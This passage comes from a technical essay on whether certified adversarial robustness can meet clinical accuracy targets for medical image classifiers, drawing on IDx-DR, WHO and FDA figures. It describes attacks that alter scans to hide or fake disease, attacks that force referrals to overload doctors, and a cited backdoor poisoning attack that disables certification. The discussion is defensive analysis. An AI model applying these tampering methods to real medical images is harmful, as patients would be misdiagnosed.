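The estimates come from a statistical model, so they differ slightly from the raw shares of 87.4% and 89.5%. The trial deliberately recruited some people at higher risk, and the specificity estimate also corrects for this.

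Both estimates exceed their goals, but the trial does not prove that the true sensitivity is above 85%, since the interval for sensitivity extends down to 81.8%. The trial formally tested only whether sensitivity was above 75% and specificity above 77.5%. According to Innolitics' *IDx-DR*, a copy of FDA's public summary, the goals reflected regulatory requirements and the number of patients the developer expected to enrol. If the true sensitivity is 85%, a trial with 149 diseased patients has an 85% chance of showing that it is above 75%. Showing that it is above 80% would have taken several times as many diseased patients.

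A sensitivity of 87% compares well with direct examination by ophthalmologists, who found 33%, 34% and 73% of cases by the same standard in studies that Abràmoff and colleagues cite. And fewer than half of people with diabetes have their eyes examined as often as recommended.

The FDA does not always require a program to meet every preset performance goal. According to Innolitics, the agency cleared another program for the same disease after a trial with only 57 diseased patients, even though one specificity result was slightly below its goal. The stated reason was that sensitivity was high, so the program would not miss patients with the disease.

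### Tuberculosis, mammography and urgent scans

In 2014 the World Health Organization (WHO) published targets for tuberculosis triage tests, which are used to decide who needs a more expensive diagnostic test. WHO's *Target product profiles for tuberculosis screening tests* replaced those targets in August 2025 and calls all such tests screening tests. It gives separate targets for three kinds of screening test, and the targets apply equally to a chest X-ray read by software and to a chemical test.

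| Kind of test | Minimum sensitivity and specificity | Optimal sensitivity and specificity |
|---|---|---|
| Accurate enough to use alone | 90% and 80% | 95% and 95% |
| Used together with a second screening test | 90% and 60% | 95% and 85% |
| Cheap and easy to use in places with little health care | 60% and 98% | 70% and 98% |

WHO derived these figures from a model with two main requirements. Screening and diagnosis together should find at least 60% of cases, although WHO accepts 50% for the minimum version of the third kind. Among the people sent on for diagnosis, about 5% should have tuberculosis, so false alarms may outnumber true ones by 19 to 1. The second requirement fixes the specificity once the other two quantities are known:

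required specificity = 1 − 19 × prevalence × sensitivity / (1 − prevalence).

With a sensitivity of 90%, the required specificity is 82.7% at a prevalence of 1% and 95.7% at 0.25%. WHO's minimum specificity of 80% at a prevalence of 1% is slightly more lenient, and about 4.3% of the people referred under it would have the disease. A test that is accurate enough for one town can therefore produce far too many false positives in a town where the disease is rarer.

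WHO accepts a sensitivity of only 60% for the third kind of test because many of the people it would reach get no test today. *WHO target product profile for TB detection at peripheral settings* (Kohli, Korobitsyn and colleagues, 2025) applies similar reasoning to diagnostic tests. It accepts lower accuracy if easier access means the test finds at least as many cases as current care does.

For mammography, the usual benchmark is radiologists' performance. The Breast Cancer Surveillance Consortium, a US research network, reported in 2017 that radiologists reading digital screening mammograms had a sensitivity of 86.9% and a specificity of 88.9%. At a prevalence of 0.5%, radiologists with these figures would recall about 11.5% of women, and about one in 26 of those recalled would have cancer. A classifier that replaces a radiologist would have to do about as well, but one that gives a second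 opinion could be useful with lower figures.

FDA also has a rule for triage software that moves urgent scans to the front of a radiologist's queue. The rule requires evidence of performance, such as sensitivity and specificity, but sets no minimum. The developer of the first such program, which detects possible strokes, set a goal of 80% for both sensitivity and specificity. A radiologist still reads every scan, so when the software misses a case, the radiologist reads it later but can still find the disease.

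### How far can an attacker shift a score?

Suppose a classifier's scores follow the earlier model of two Gaussian classes with equal standard deviations, and its sensitivity and specificity are both 90%. Its threshold is then 1.28 standard deviations from each class mean. If an attacker can shift any score by a quarter of a standard deviation, that margin shrinks to 1.03, and sensitivity and specificity both fall to 84.9%, just below IDx-DR's sensitivity goal.

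| Sensitivity and specificity without an attack | Shift of 0.1 | Shift of 0.25 | Shift of 0.5 | Shift of 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 88.1% | 84.9% | 78.3% | 61.1% |
| 95% | 93.9% | 91.8% | 87.4% | 74.0% |
| 99% | 98.7% | 98.1% | 96.6% | 90.8% |

If IDx-DR's scores followed this model, a shift of only 0.10 standard deviations would lower its sensitivity from 87.2% to 85%, while it would take a shift of 0.39 to lower its specificity to 82.5%. A lower threshold would balance these margins. The program would then have a sensitivity of 90.0% and a specificity of 88.1% on ordinary images, and it could meet both goals under any shift of up to 0.24.

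A change to the image of ℓ2 length R can shift the score by at most L × R, where L is the classifier's Lipschitz constant, so a small lesion can move the score only slightly. The bright spot of 3 by 3 pixels in the previous section had an ℓ2 length of 0.9. If diseased images differ from healthy ones only by such a spot, the mean scores of the two classes differ by at most 0.9 × L. For 90% sensitivity and specificity, those means must be 2.56 standard deviations apart, so one standard deviation is at most 0.35 × L.

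A quarter of a standard deviation is then at most 0.088 × L. The Lipschitz bound can therefore guarantee about 85% sensitivity and specificity only up to a radius of 0.09. A change of that size, spread evenly over a 512 by 512 image, alters each pixel by less than a twentieth of one brightness step. The maximum radius grows in proportion to the lesion's ℓ2 size.

### Does standard accuracy stay above the threshold?

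Nearly all patients' images will probably be free of tampering, so a certified classifier first has to be accurate enough on ordinary images. Its certified sensitivity and specificity may also have to reach the clinical threshold, but that is a separate question.

IDx-DR exceeded its sensitivity goal by 2.2 points and its specificity goal by 8.2 points. In Bunzel's comparison, robust networks were on average 3.5 to 17.5 points lower in standard accuracy than ordinary networks with matching architectures, depending on the dataset and radius. Only two of the 184 matched networks were more accurate than their ordinary counterparts, each by about 0.4 points. Certified training usually reduces accuracy even more.

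These losses may not carry over to retinal photographs, because Bunzel's networks classify everyday pictures. The few losses measured on medical images are smaller. Alhamoud and colleagues trained one tissue classifier on attacked images and another with TRADES. At the hospitals whose images were used for training, the first lost 2.2 points of standard accuracy and the second lost 3.9.

A loss of accuracy can also come from either missed cases or false alarms. About 24% of the people analysed in the IDx-DR trial had the disease. If robust training lowered accuracy by 3.5 points and every additional error was a missed case, sensitivity would fall by 14 points to about 73%. If the additional errors were all false alarms instead, specificity would fall to about 86% and the program would still meet both goals.

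The developer can shift this split by adjusting the threshold, so the 2.2-point margin understates how much accuracy the program can lose. In the Gaussian model, a program with IDx-DR's results could reach 89.1% on both measures with a balanced threshold. A program whose classes were separated just enough to meet the two goals would reach 83.8% on both. Robust training could therefore lower both measures by up to 5.3 points at the balanced threshold, and some threshold would still meet both goals. CIFAR-10 networks lose an average of 3.5 points when trained against ℓ2 attacks, which is within that limit, and 7.6 points when trained against ℓ∞ attacks, which exceeds it.

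These calculations treat the trial's estimates as exact. A classifier that only just meets its goals by these calculations has roughly an even chance of missing one of them in its own trial, so a careful developer would keep part of the 5.3 points in reserve.

### Does certified accuracy reach the threshold?

The certified results on medical images are further from clinical use. On the COVID X-rays, few-shot PromptSmooth had a certified accuracy of 58.0% at an ℓ2 radius of 0.1, so at least one of its certified sensitivity and certified specificity was at most 58.0%. The lowest figure in WHO's table is 60%, so the classifier's certified performance could not meet any of the pairs of targets above.

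The same method certified correct answers for 78.2% of colon tissue images in a task with nine classes. Mistaking one kind of healthy tissue for another counts as an error in that task, but it would not matter in a test that only looks for cancer. Certified sensitivity and specificity for cancer could therefore be higher than 78.2%, or one could be much lower. The researchers could calculate both from the votes they already have.

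A certified sensitivity above 85% would guarantee that the classifier finds more than 85% of diseased patients even if an attacker altered every scan by up to the certified radius. This is much stricter than the requirement IDx-DR had to meet, and it may be stricter than a hospital needs.

Suppose an ordinary classifier has IDx-DR's sensitivity of 87.2% but finds nobody under attack. A certified one has a sensitivity of 83.7% on ordinary images and a certified sensitivity of 40%. If a share a of the diseased patients' scans has been attacked, the overall sensitivities are

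- ordinary classifier: 87.2% × (1 − a)
- certified classifier: at least 83.7% × (1 − a) + 40% × a.

The guarantee offsets the additional missed cases only if attackers alter more than 8% of scans. If they alter one scan in a thousand, the certified classifier could miss about 35 more patients out of every 1,000, while its certificates would protect fewer than one. Its true robustness may be higher than the certified figure, but even if it kept its full 83.7% under attack, attackers would have to alter 4% of scans before that robustness offset the additional missed cases.

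In the drug-trial and insurance frauds described in the previous section, attackers could alter a much larger share of the scans, which could make a certificate worth the lost accuracy. An insurer would compare specificities instead, because the altered scans come from healthy patients.

### How many patients would a trial need?

Testers can measure certified sensitivity in a trial without attacking the classifier. They run the certifier on each diseased patient's image and count the predictions that are both correct and certified at the chosen radius. They can use the same statistics as for ordinary sensitivity.

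Suppose a developer wants to show that certified sensitivity is above p₀ when its true value is p₁. With the error rate of the IDx-DR trial (2.5%, one-sided) and an 85% chance of success, the number of diseased patients required is about

n = [(1.96 × √(p₀(1 − p₀)) + 1.036 × √(p₁(1 − p₁))) / (p₁ − p₀)]².

With p₀ = 75% and p₁ = 85%, this gives the 149 patients that Abràmoff and colleagues planned for. In the table, p₀ is 85%, and the last two columns give the number of people to examine at the prevalence in the IDx-DR trial and in breast screening.

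| True certified sensitivity | Diseased patients needed | People examined, 24% prevalence | People examined, 0.5% prevalence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 87.2% | 2,261 | 9,400 | 452,000 |
| 90% | 409 | 1,700 | 82,000 |
| 92% | 197 | 820 | 39,000 |
| 95% | 86 | 360 | 17,000 |

To succeed, a trial of a classifier whose certified sensitivity matched IDx-DR's ordinary sensitivity would need more than eleven times as many diseased patients as IDx-DR's trial had. With the same number of diseased patients, 198, the classifier would need correct and certified answers for at least 179, six more than IDx-DR got right without a certificate. With the other retinal program's 57 diseased patients, it would need at least 54. The smallest trial that could succeed has 23 diseased patients, and the classifier would need a correct and certified answer for every one.

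Computing a certificate takes no further patient visits, so the images need not come from a new trial. A developer could use diseased cases from archives or earlier trials, provided nobody had used them to train or tune the classifier. Selecting diseased cases this way makes it easier to reach 409, but the cases have to resemble those in clinical use. A collection of large, obvious tumours would make certified sensitivity look too high.

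The trial plan also has to state how it counts images for which the program gives no answer. In the IDx-DR trial, the program rejected the photographs of 33 people because of poor quality, and 10 of those people had the disease. The reported sensitivity excludes those 10, and counting them as missed would lower it to 173 of 208, or 83.2%, which is below the goal. *Real-world performance of the AI diagnostic system IDx-DR* also found lower sensitivity and specificity when it included patients without a usable image. How a trial counts these images could matter more for certified programs, because a smoothed classifier abstains when its vote is too close, even on a sharp photograph.

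### When the test labels are wrong

All of these calculations assume that the testers know who has the disease. In the first section's screening example, wrong labels halved the measured sensitivity of a perfect classifier. Wrong labels also lower measured sensitivity when the disease is more common. Suppose a trial has 10,000 participants, 500 of them (5%) have the disease, and the records mislabel a random 2% of each group. The records then label 680 people as diseased, 490 correctly and 190 wrongly. Of those 680, a perfect classifier flags only the 490 who have the disease, so its measured sensitivity is 490/680, or 72%.

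Its measured specificity is still 99.9%. If the perfect classifier had a valid certificate for every answer, its certified sensitivity would also be 72%.

| Prevalence | Measured sensitivity of a perfect classifier, 2% of labels wrong | The same, 0.5% of labels wrong | Error rate at which it measures 85% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 24% | 93.9% | 98.4% | 5.3% |
| 5% | 72.1% | 91.3% | 0.92% |
| 0.5% | 19.8% | 50.0% | 0.09% |

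At a prevalence of 0.5%, one wrong label per 1,000 people can make a perfect classifier miss a sensitivity goal of 85%. A low certified sensitivity on a screening dataset may therefore be due more to label errors than to the classifier or the certificate.

An adjudicated reference standard, such as a majority vote of several experts, removes most independent errors. With three readers who each err on 2% of images, the perfect classifier in the 5% example would score 97.8%. The IDx-DR trial used a majority vote of three experienced readers who did not know the program's answers. The readers also had better images than the program did, taken by professional photographers and covering more than twice as much of the retina.

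Errors that all the readers share remain, as the trial showed. It also used optical coherence tomography, a scan that measures the thickness of the retina, and found 19 people with swelling at the retina's centre. The readers had identified only six of them from the photographs alone. When Abràmoff and colleagues improved the reference standard by adding these scans to the definition of disease, the program's sensitivity fell only slightly, from 87.2% to 85.9%, because it had flagged 16 of the 19.

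A better reference standard can also reveal disease that does not appear in a classifier's input. An almost identical version of the program had a sensitivity of 97% in an earlier laboratory study, where experts based their labels on the same photographs that the program received. Abràmoff and colleagues attribute the fall to 87% in the trial partly to the wider and better images used for its labels, and partly to less experienced photographers and a less selected group of patients. Some of the disease visible in the wider images lies outside the area covered by the program's photographs, which is a limit of the data.

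Missing labels add further uncertainty. The readers could not complete a grading for 40 people in the trial. If the program had been wrong about all 40, its sensitivity would have been 80.7%.

Having three experts label every image is expensive when disease is rare, but most of the damage from wrong labels comes from healthy people labelled "diseased". In the example of 10,000 people, experts could recheck only the 680 with that label and correct the 190 that are wrong. They should recheck all 680, whatever the classifier answered, because if they recheck only the cases where it disagrees with the label, every correction will improve its measured performance.

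### What regulators ask about adversarial attacks

When FDA authorised IDx-DR, it created a category for similar retinal programs and set legally binding requirements for them. According to Innolitics' copy of the summary, developers must report sensitivity and specificity with confidence intervals and have a process for managing cybersecurity vulnerabilities. They must also measure how much the program's output varies with the camera and the person taking the photograph. The requirements include no minimum accuracy or proof of robustness.

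IDx-DR's developer tested how the program's answers varied across operators and cameras, using 240 sets of images from 24 people, and found 99.6% agreement. This is direct evidence about ordinary changes to an image, which small-radius certificates mostly do not cover. The cybersecurity part of the summary deals with measures against threats such as malware, loss of data integrity and attacks that make the server unavailable. These measures can stop an outsider from altering an image on its way to the program, but they cannot stop a clinic from altering the image before sending it.

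FDA has since drafted general guidance on AI in medical devices, *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Device Software Functions* (2025). Its cybersecurity section includes model evasion (altering an input so that a model misclassifies it) among the threats that developers should consider, but "should" in FDA guidance means recommended, not required. The guidance was still a draft in July 2026, according to FDA's page, although an FDA agenda had listed it among the documents to finalise, on the lower-priority of two lists. Taylor (2026), in *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year*, reports that AI is again among the agency's guidance priorities for the 2027 fiscal year.

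FDA's separate guidance on cybersecurity in medical devices, finalised in 2023 and revised in 2025, recommends that manufacturers model likely threats and test their defences. A US law also requires makers of connected devices to have a plan for dealing with vulnerabilities. A manufacturer could include adversarial images in its threat model and offer a certificate as one piece of evidence that its defence works, though neither the guidance nor the law calls for one.

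Adding a certificate to a program already on the market would probably require new evidence of ordinary accuracy, because certified training produces a different network. When IDx-DR's developer applied to sell version 2.3, FDA compared it with version 2.0, and Innolitics lists sensitivities of 87.7% and 87.4%. A certified version several points less sensitive might have trouble passing this comparison even if it exceeded 85%. FDA's final guidance, *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025), covers plans that developers submit in advance for changes to AI software. A developer who expects to add robust training later could describe it in such a plan.

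Article 15 of the European Union's AI Act requires high-risk AI systems, which include many medical devices, to have an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. Where appropriate, developers must take measures to prevent, detect and respond to attacks, including inputs designed to make a model err and attacks on training data. The article does not specify a perturbation radius, norm or minimum accuracy, and it does not require a robustness certificate.

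These duties do not apply yet. According to a July 2026 report in The National Law Review, the EU has postponed the rules for high-risk systems to 2 December 2027, or to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that other EU safety laws already cover, such as medical devices. Until then, and probably afterwards, a developer can choose between a certificate, tests with known attacks, and checks that detect tampered images. Only the certificate covers attacks not yet invented, but a regulator may reasonably give more weight to a program that finds disease in more patients on ordinary scans.

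## Can referral to a doctor or unequal error costs close the gap?

If a certified classifier can refer some scans to a doctor, or needs protection against only one kind of error, fewer of its answers need a proof of robustness.

### Answering only with a certificate

Lorenz, Kwiatkowska and Fritz (2021), in *Availability Attacks Against Neural Network Certifiers Based on Backdoors*, distinguish two uses of a certifier. Offline, testers run it on a test set before release to estimate certified accuracy. Online, the program runs it on each new input. If the proof fails, the program abstains and hands the case to a fallback, such as a human operator. In a hospital, the fallback would be a doctor who reads the scan.

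Suppose the program answers only if the scan it receives has a certificate of radius R or more. If an attacker alters a scan by at most R and the program still answers, its answer is the same as the classifier's answer to the original scan, by the argument in the first section. The attacker therefore cannot turn a correct answer into a wrong one, even if the original scan had no certificate.

In an invented group of 1,000 patients, 100 have the disease. The classifier alone finds 87 of them and clears 810 of the 900 healthy patients. At radius R, it certifies 53 of its answers for diseased patients (50 right and 3 wrong) and 615 for healthy ones (600 right and 15 wrong). At radius 2R, it certifies 20 answers for diseased patients and 200 for healthy ones, all correct.

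| | Missed by the program | False alarms by the program | Referred |
|---|---|---|---|
| No referral, no attack | 13 | 90 | 0 |
| No referral, every scan attacked | up to 50 | up to 300 | 0 |
| Referral, no attack | 3 | 15 | 332 |
| Referral, every scan attacked | up to 13 | up to 90 | up to 780 |

An attack can still raise the number of missed patients from 3 to 13. The classifier gets all 13 wrong on the original scans, but ten of those answers have no certificate, so a doctor would normally see those ten patients. An attacker can push these scans deeper into the "healthy" region until the wrong answers have certificates.

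If a referral counts as catching the disease, the guaranteed sensitivity is the classifier's ordinary 87%, which is above IDx-DR's goal of 85%. Without referral, the guaranteed sensitivity is only the certified 50%. Referral can therefore close the gap in theory, as long as the certified classifier is accurate enough on ordinary scans.

Doctors also make mistakes. If they read the referred scans as well as US radiologists read screening mammograms (86.9% sensitivity and 88.9% specificity), then without an attack the combined system misses about 9 patients and raises about 47 false alarms. Under the worst attack, it misses about 22 patients, because the attacker gets the 13 wrong answers and forces as many of the other patients as possible into referral. Referred scans are probably harder than average, so the real figures would be worse.

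A hospital that mainly wants to avoid missing disease could let the program clear patients only when its "healthy" answer is certified, and have doctors read all other scans. Doctors would then read 397 scans per 1,000 patients instead of 332, but the program could no longer raise a false alarm by itself, which seems worth the 65 extra readings.

### Forcing referrals

An attacker who cannot change an answer may still remove its certificate. For Lipschitz-bounded networks and randomized smoothing, altering a scan by some distance shrinks its certified radius by at most that distance, apart from sampling error. A change of size R therefore cannot force a referral if the original scan was certified at 2R. In the example, this protects 220 patients from forced referral, but the attacker can send the other 780 to a doctor.

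An attacker can overload the doctors by altering far fewer scans. The program normally answers 668 cases, and an attacker can force 448 of them into referral. Altering a random 15% of all scans would add about 67 referrals, a fifth more than the doctors had planned for. But the hospital would notice the surge, whereas a wrong answer from an ordinary classifier gives no warning.

Referral rates could be high even without an attack. On colon tissue, few-shot PromptSmooth certified a correct answer for 35.6% of images at an ℓ2 radius of 0.75, and its standard accuracy was 75.6%. A laboratory that referred every image without a certificate at that radius would send between 40% and 64% of its images to a doctor, depending on how many wrong answers also had certificates.

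Lorenz and colleagues force referrals by tampering with training instead. Their attack plants a backdoor, a hidden response to a trigger such as a small pattern in the image. Test images do not contain the trigger, so certified accuracy looks normal before release. Once the attacker adds the trigger to an input, the certifier fails to certify the prediction, even if it is still correct. Poisoning 1% of the training data reduced certified robustness by up to 95 percentage points, and existing backdoor defences, adapted to this attack, had little or no effect. Hospitals that buy trained networks and developers who use images from unverified sources are exposed to this risk.

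### Does the option to abstain make robustness easier?

Tramèr (2021) proves in *Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them* that letting a classifier abstain can at most double the radius at which it can be robust. A classifier that can abstain is robust with rejection at ε if it classifies the original input correctly and, for every change up to size ε, either gives the correct answer or abstains. From any such classifier, Tramèr constructs one that never abstains and is as robust at ε/2 as the first is at ε.

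If the program abstains on an altered input, the new classifier searches within ε/2 of it for an input that the program does answer, and gives the same answer. When the alteration is at most ε/2, the search can always find such an input, because the original is one. Any answer it finds is correct, because every input it searches lies within ε of the original. The search takes far too much computation to be practical, but because such a classifier exists in principle, limits on robust classification also apply to abstaining programs, at twice the radius. In the earlier example from Tsipras and colleagues, a program that correctly answers 99% of unaltered inputs can therefore be robust with rejection on at most 19% of them at a radius of 0.12.

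Tramèr also proves the converse, which certified classifiers can put into practice. AD-CERT certified correct answers for 65.1% of CIFAR-10 images at an ℓ∞ radius of 2/255. If the classifier abstains whenever the image it receives has no certificate at that radius, an attack of up to 4/255 on any of those 65.1% can cause an abstention but not a wrong answer. The image halfway between the original and the altered one is within 2/255 of both, so if both are certified, they must get the same answer.

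The theorem counts an abstention on an unaltered image as an error, but a hospital would simply send that scan to a doctor. The theorem therefore limits how much work the program can take over, but it doesn't set a minimum on how many patients the program and doctors together will miss.

Other papers find the same drawback. *Robust Adversarial Classification via Abstaining* (2021) proves that a tradeoff between ordinary performance and robustness remains whatever region the designer chooses for abstaining. *An Analysis of Robustness of Non-Lipschitz Networks* (2020) shows that abstaining can make provable robustness possible in a setting where it is otherwise provably hard, but notes that a classifier that often abstains on natural inputs becomes trivial. *Playing it Safe* (Laidlaw, 2019) trains a classifier together with the region where it abstains. This was more accurate and robust than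 abstaining near the decision boundary, but the evidence comes from attacks, not proofs.

A program that refers every patient to a doctor never makes a mistake, so error rates mean little without the referral rate. *Robust Privacy* (2026) notes that smoothed classifiers abstain more often on difficult tasks, and that an attack may then fail only because the model abstains. Its attack experiments therefore force the model to return a label every time. Its reported certified radii count every failed certification as an abstention.

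A program could also abstain where the label is doubtful instead of where the proof fails. Zhang and Evans tried this on a robust CIFAR-10 classifier, leaving out the 2% of test images on which human labellers disagreed most with the recorded label. Standard accuracy rose from 89.7% to 90.3%, and accuracy under attack from 59.5% to 60.4%. These figures imply that the classifier withstood the attack on only about 30 of the 200 images left out, but 200 images were too few for their removal to raise overall accuracy much.

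This kind of abstention guarantees nothing about the images the program still classifies. It also needs several people to label each image, so in a clinic the doctors would have to read the scan before the program could decide whether to refer it. A second network could predict when doctors would disagree, but an attacker could try to fool that network too.

### Certifying only the costly errors

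Calling a melanoma benign is much worse than confusing it with another skin cancer. In *Provably Cost-Sensitive Adversarial Defense via Randomized Smoothing*, a paper presented at the ICML conference in 2025, Xin, Chen and colleagues (2023) compute certificates that ignore harmless confusions. The user gives a cost for each pair of true class and wrong answer. For a correctly classified image, the cost-sensitive radius is

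R = (σ/2) × (Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_C)),

where p_A is the vote share of the correct answer and p_C is the largest vote share of any wrong answer that carries a cost. The ordinary formula uses the largest share of any wrong answer at all.

Suppose a melanoma gets 60% of the votes for "melanoma", 35% for "other cancer" and 5% for "benign", with σ = 0.5. The ordinary radius is 0.16. If only "benign" counts as an error, the radius is 0.47. A change smaller than 0.47 might turn the answer into "other cancer" but cannot turn it into "benign".

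The program computes both radii from the same votes and reports the larger. Each radius has a failure probability of at most α, but choosing the larger can raise this to 1.5α. A slightly stricter setting would correct this.

With only two classes, every error on a diseased patient is the costly one, so the two formulas give the same radius. Any gain in a "healthy or diseased" test must therefore come from training. Margin-CS, the training method Xin and colleagues propose, adds a penalty for small certified radii and weights it by cost. The table compares it at an ℓ2 radius of 0.5 with MACER, an earlier method that enlarges certified radii without regard to cost.

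| Data and protected class | Method | Overall accuracy | Certified accuracy, protected class |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, cats | MACER | 65.9% | 27.3% |
| CIFAR-10, cats | Margin-CS | 67.5% | 54.8% |
| ImageNet, street signs | MACER | 58.5% | 66.0% |
| ImageNet, street signs | Margin-CS | 53.4% | 84.0% |
| HAM10000, malignant lesions | MACER | 82.7% | 21.1% |
| HAM10000, malignant lesions | Margin-CS | 83.2% | 34.4% |

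On ImageNet, protecting one class out of 1,000 lowered overall accuracy by five points. On CIFAR-10, average accuracy doesn't show how much individual classes suffer. Margin-CS reduced the error on cats from 40.1% to 11.1%, but the share of dogs misclassified as cats rose from 13.6% to 44.3%. The medical equivalent would be a large rise in false alarms for the harmless condition that looks most like the disease. A heavier penalty lowers overall accuracy further. In one series of CIFAR-10 tests, certified accuracy on the protected class rose from 22% to 81% while overall accuracy fell from 69% to 58%.

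In the HAM10000 experiment, Xin and colleagues classified skin lesions as benign or malignant and weighted a missed cancer ten times as heavily as a false alarm. Their certified figure appears to cover only malignant lesions, since it never exceeds sensitivity and nearly equals it for one method that found almost no cancers. Margin-CS had a sensitivity of 41.3%, compared with 25.0% for MACER. Margin-CS's precision of 52% implies a specificity of roughly 92%, but Xin and colleagues do not report certified specificity.

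This is a clear improvement, but the classifier is far from ready for clinical use. By the paper's class counts, about 16% of the lesions are malignant, so answering "benign" every time would be right for about 84% of the whole dataset, slightly more than Margin-CS achieves. Among 1,000 such patients, 162 would have cancer, and the classifier would find 67 of them and certify 56.

A developer could also lower the vote threshold so that the program answers "malignant" whenever that class gets at least 10% of the votes, instead of 50%. With σ = 0.5, this adds 0.64 to the radius of every "malignant" answer and subtracts 0.64 from the radius of every "benign" one, by the earlier argument about a shifted cloud of noisy copies. A lesion with half its votes for "malignant" goes from a radius of 0 to 0.64, while a mole with 5% of its votes for "malignant" drops from 0.82 to 0.18. The developer can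 use the unequal costs of the two errors to choose the threshold, but any change that increases the radius for one class reduces it for the other.

### Certificates for one class

Some networks are designed to protect a single class. *Asymmetric Certified Robustness via Feature-Convex Neural Networks* (Pfrommer, Anderson and colleagues, 2023) considers a sensitive class and an ordinary one. The network transforms the image with a simple map φ, whose Lipschitz constant L is known, then computes a score with a convex function g. If the score is positive, the network assigns the image to the sensitive class.

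A convex function never falls below any of its tangents. The slope at the unaltered image therefore limits how fast the score can drop anywhere, and the answer cannot change within

R = g(φ(x)) / (L × ‖∇g(φ(x))‖),

where ∇g is the slope of g. (For radii in ℓ2 the slope's length is also in ℓ2, but for ℓ∞ it is the sum of the absolute values.) With a score of 2, a slope of length 4 and L = √2, the radius is 0.35. CalCErt's use of the slope at a single point was not a proof, but here convexity makes it one. The other class gets no such certificate, because a convex function can rise much faster than its tangent.

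Computing a certificate takes one forward and one backward pass. On CIFAR-10 cats and dogs, this took 0.0018 seconds per image, compared with about 5.8 seconds for randomized smoothing. The certified radii were comparable to those of other methods in ℓ2 and ℓ∞, with the clearest gains in ℓ1, which adds up the absolute changes to all pixels. The main experiments covered digits, clothing, cats and dogs, and malware, but no medical images.

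Convexity also restricts what the network can learn. Without the map φ, a convex network trained to tell cats from dogs reached only 73.4% accuracy on its training images. The paper shows that some convex network classifies all of these images correctly, but finding one by training remains an open problem.

Pfrommer and colleagues justify protecting only one class by citing examples such as spam, where the sender always wants to pass as harmless. In medicine, the direction of attack depends on who handles the scan. The drug company in the frauds described earlier wants to hide disease, as would an applicant for life insurance or a pilot's licence. The clinic wants to fake disease, as would someone claiming a disability pension. A program that serves only one of these purposes could use a one-sided certificate, but a general hospital may face both kinds of attacker.

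The direction also matters for referral. If the network can certify only "diseased" answers, testers can use these certificates before release to prove that an attacker could hide at most a certain share of cases. When a scan arrives, a certified "diseased" answer proves only that nobody faked the disease with a small change to the image. A "healthy" answer has no certificate, so the hospital cannot tell which cleared patients need a second look. To refer doubtful "healthy" answers, the developer would have to make "healthy" the sensitive class, the opposite of the choice in the malware example. The certified radius would also have to be smaller than the change that the smallest important lesion makes to the image.

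### Adding an ordinary network

A developer could send uncertified scans to a more accurate ordinary network instead of a doctor, which would add no work for doctors. In the example of 1,000 patients, the system would use the certified network's 668 certified answers, 18 of which are wrong. If the ordinary network were right on 95% of the other 332, the system would make about 35 errors, compared with 103 for the certified network alone.

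Sending scans without a sufficient certificate to an ordinary network reduces what the certificates protect. An attacker can alter a scan so that it loses its certificate and the ordinary network then misclassifies it. If the system switches networks when the certified radius falls below c, an attack of size R can do this unless the original scan had a certified radius of at least R + c. With c = R, only 220 correct answers are guaranteed, compared with 650 for the certified network alone. A smaller c restores most of the guarantee but sends fewer scans to the more accurate ordinary network.

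Another option is to average the two networks' class probabilities, with weight w on the robust one and 1 − w on the ordinary one. In the worst case, an attacker makes the ordinary network completely confident in a wrong class. The average still picks the robust network's top class if that network gives it a probability more than (1 − w)/w higher than any other class. This difference can't exceed 1, so a certificate of this kind requires w to be above one half.

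For a smoothed classifier that uses its vote shares as probabilities, the radius of the average is

R = σ × (Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(1/(2w))).

With σ = 0.5 and p_A = 0.9, the smoothed classifier alone has a radius of 0.64. Averaging it with the ordinary network, with weight w on the smoothed classifier, reduces the radius to 0.48 at w = 0.8 and 0.16 at w = 0.6. The average has a certificate only for images that the smoothed classifier already classifies with very high confidence, and the ordinary network mostly improves answers that had little or no certified protection.

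MixedNUTS, by Bai and colleagues, combines a robust and a non-robust classifier. Bunzel found that it had the highest standard accuracy of the 98 robust CIFAR-10 networks in the ℓ∞ setting. Its accuracy of about 95.2% was 4.3 points below that of the best ordinary classifier, while the most robust network was 5.9 points below. However, the leaderboard tests robustness with attacks, so this result doesn't show how many of MixedNUTS's answers could be certified.

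### What doctors would have to do

None of the experiments described in this section included doctors. The 1,000-patient example assumes that doctors read referred scans as accurately as any others, but these scans would be unusually difficult, and doctors might have to read them under time pressure. Doctors might also treat a referral as a sign of disease, which would cause more false alarms, or become careless after hundreds of referrals of healthy people.

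A trial could measure these effects by giving doctors a mix of referred and ordinary scans and telling only some of the doctors which scans the program had referred. It should include a period with far more referrals than usual, because an attacker could cause one. The main results would be the combined sensitivity and specificity of the doctors and the program, and the reading time per patient. If doctors still have to read most of the scans, as they might with the colon tissue classifier, the hospital may reasonably decide to have doctors read every scan.
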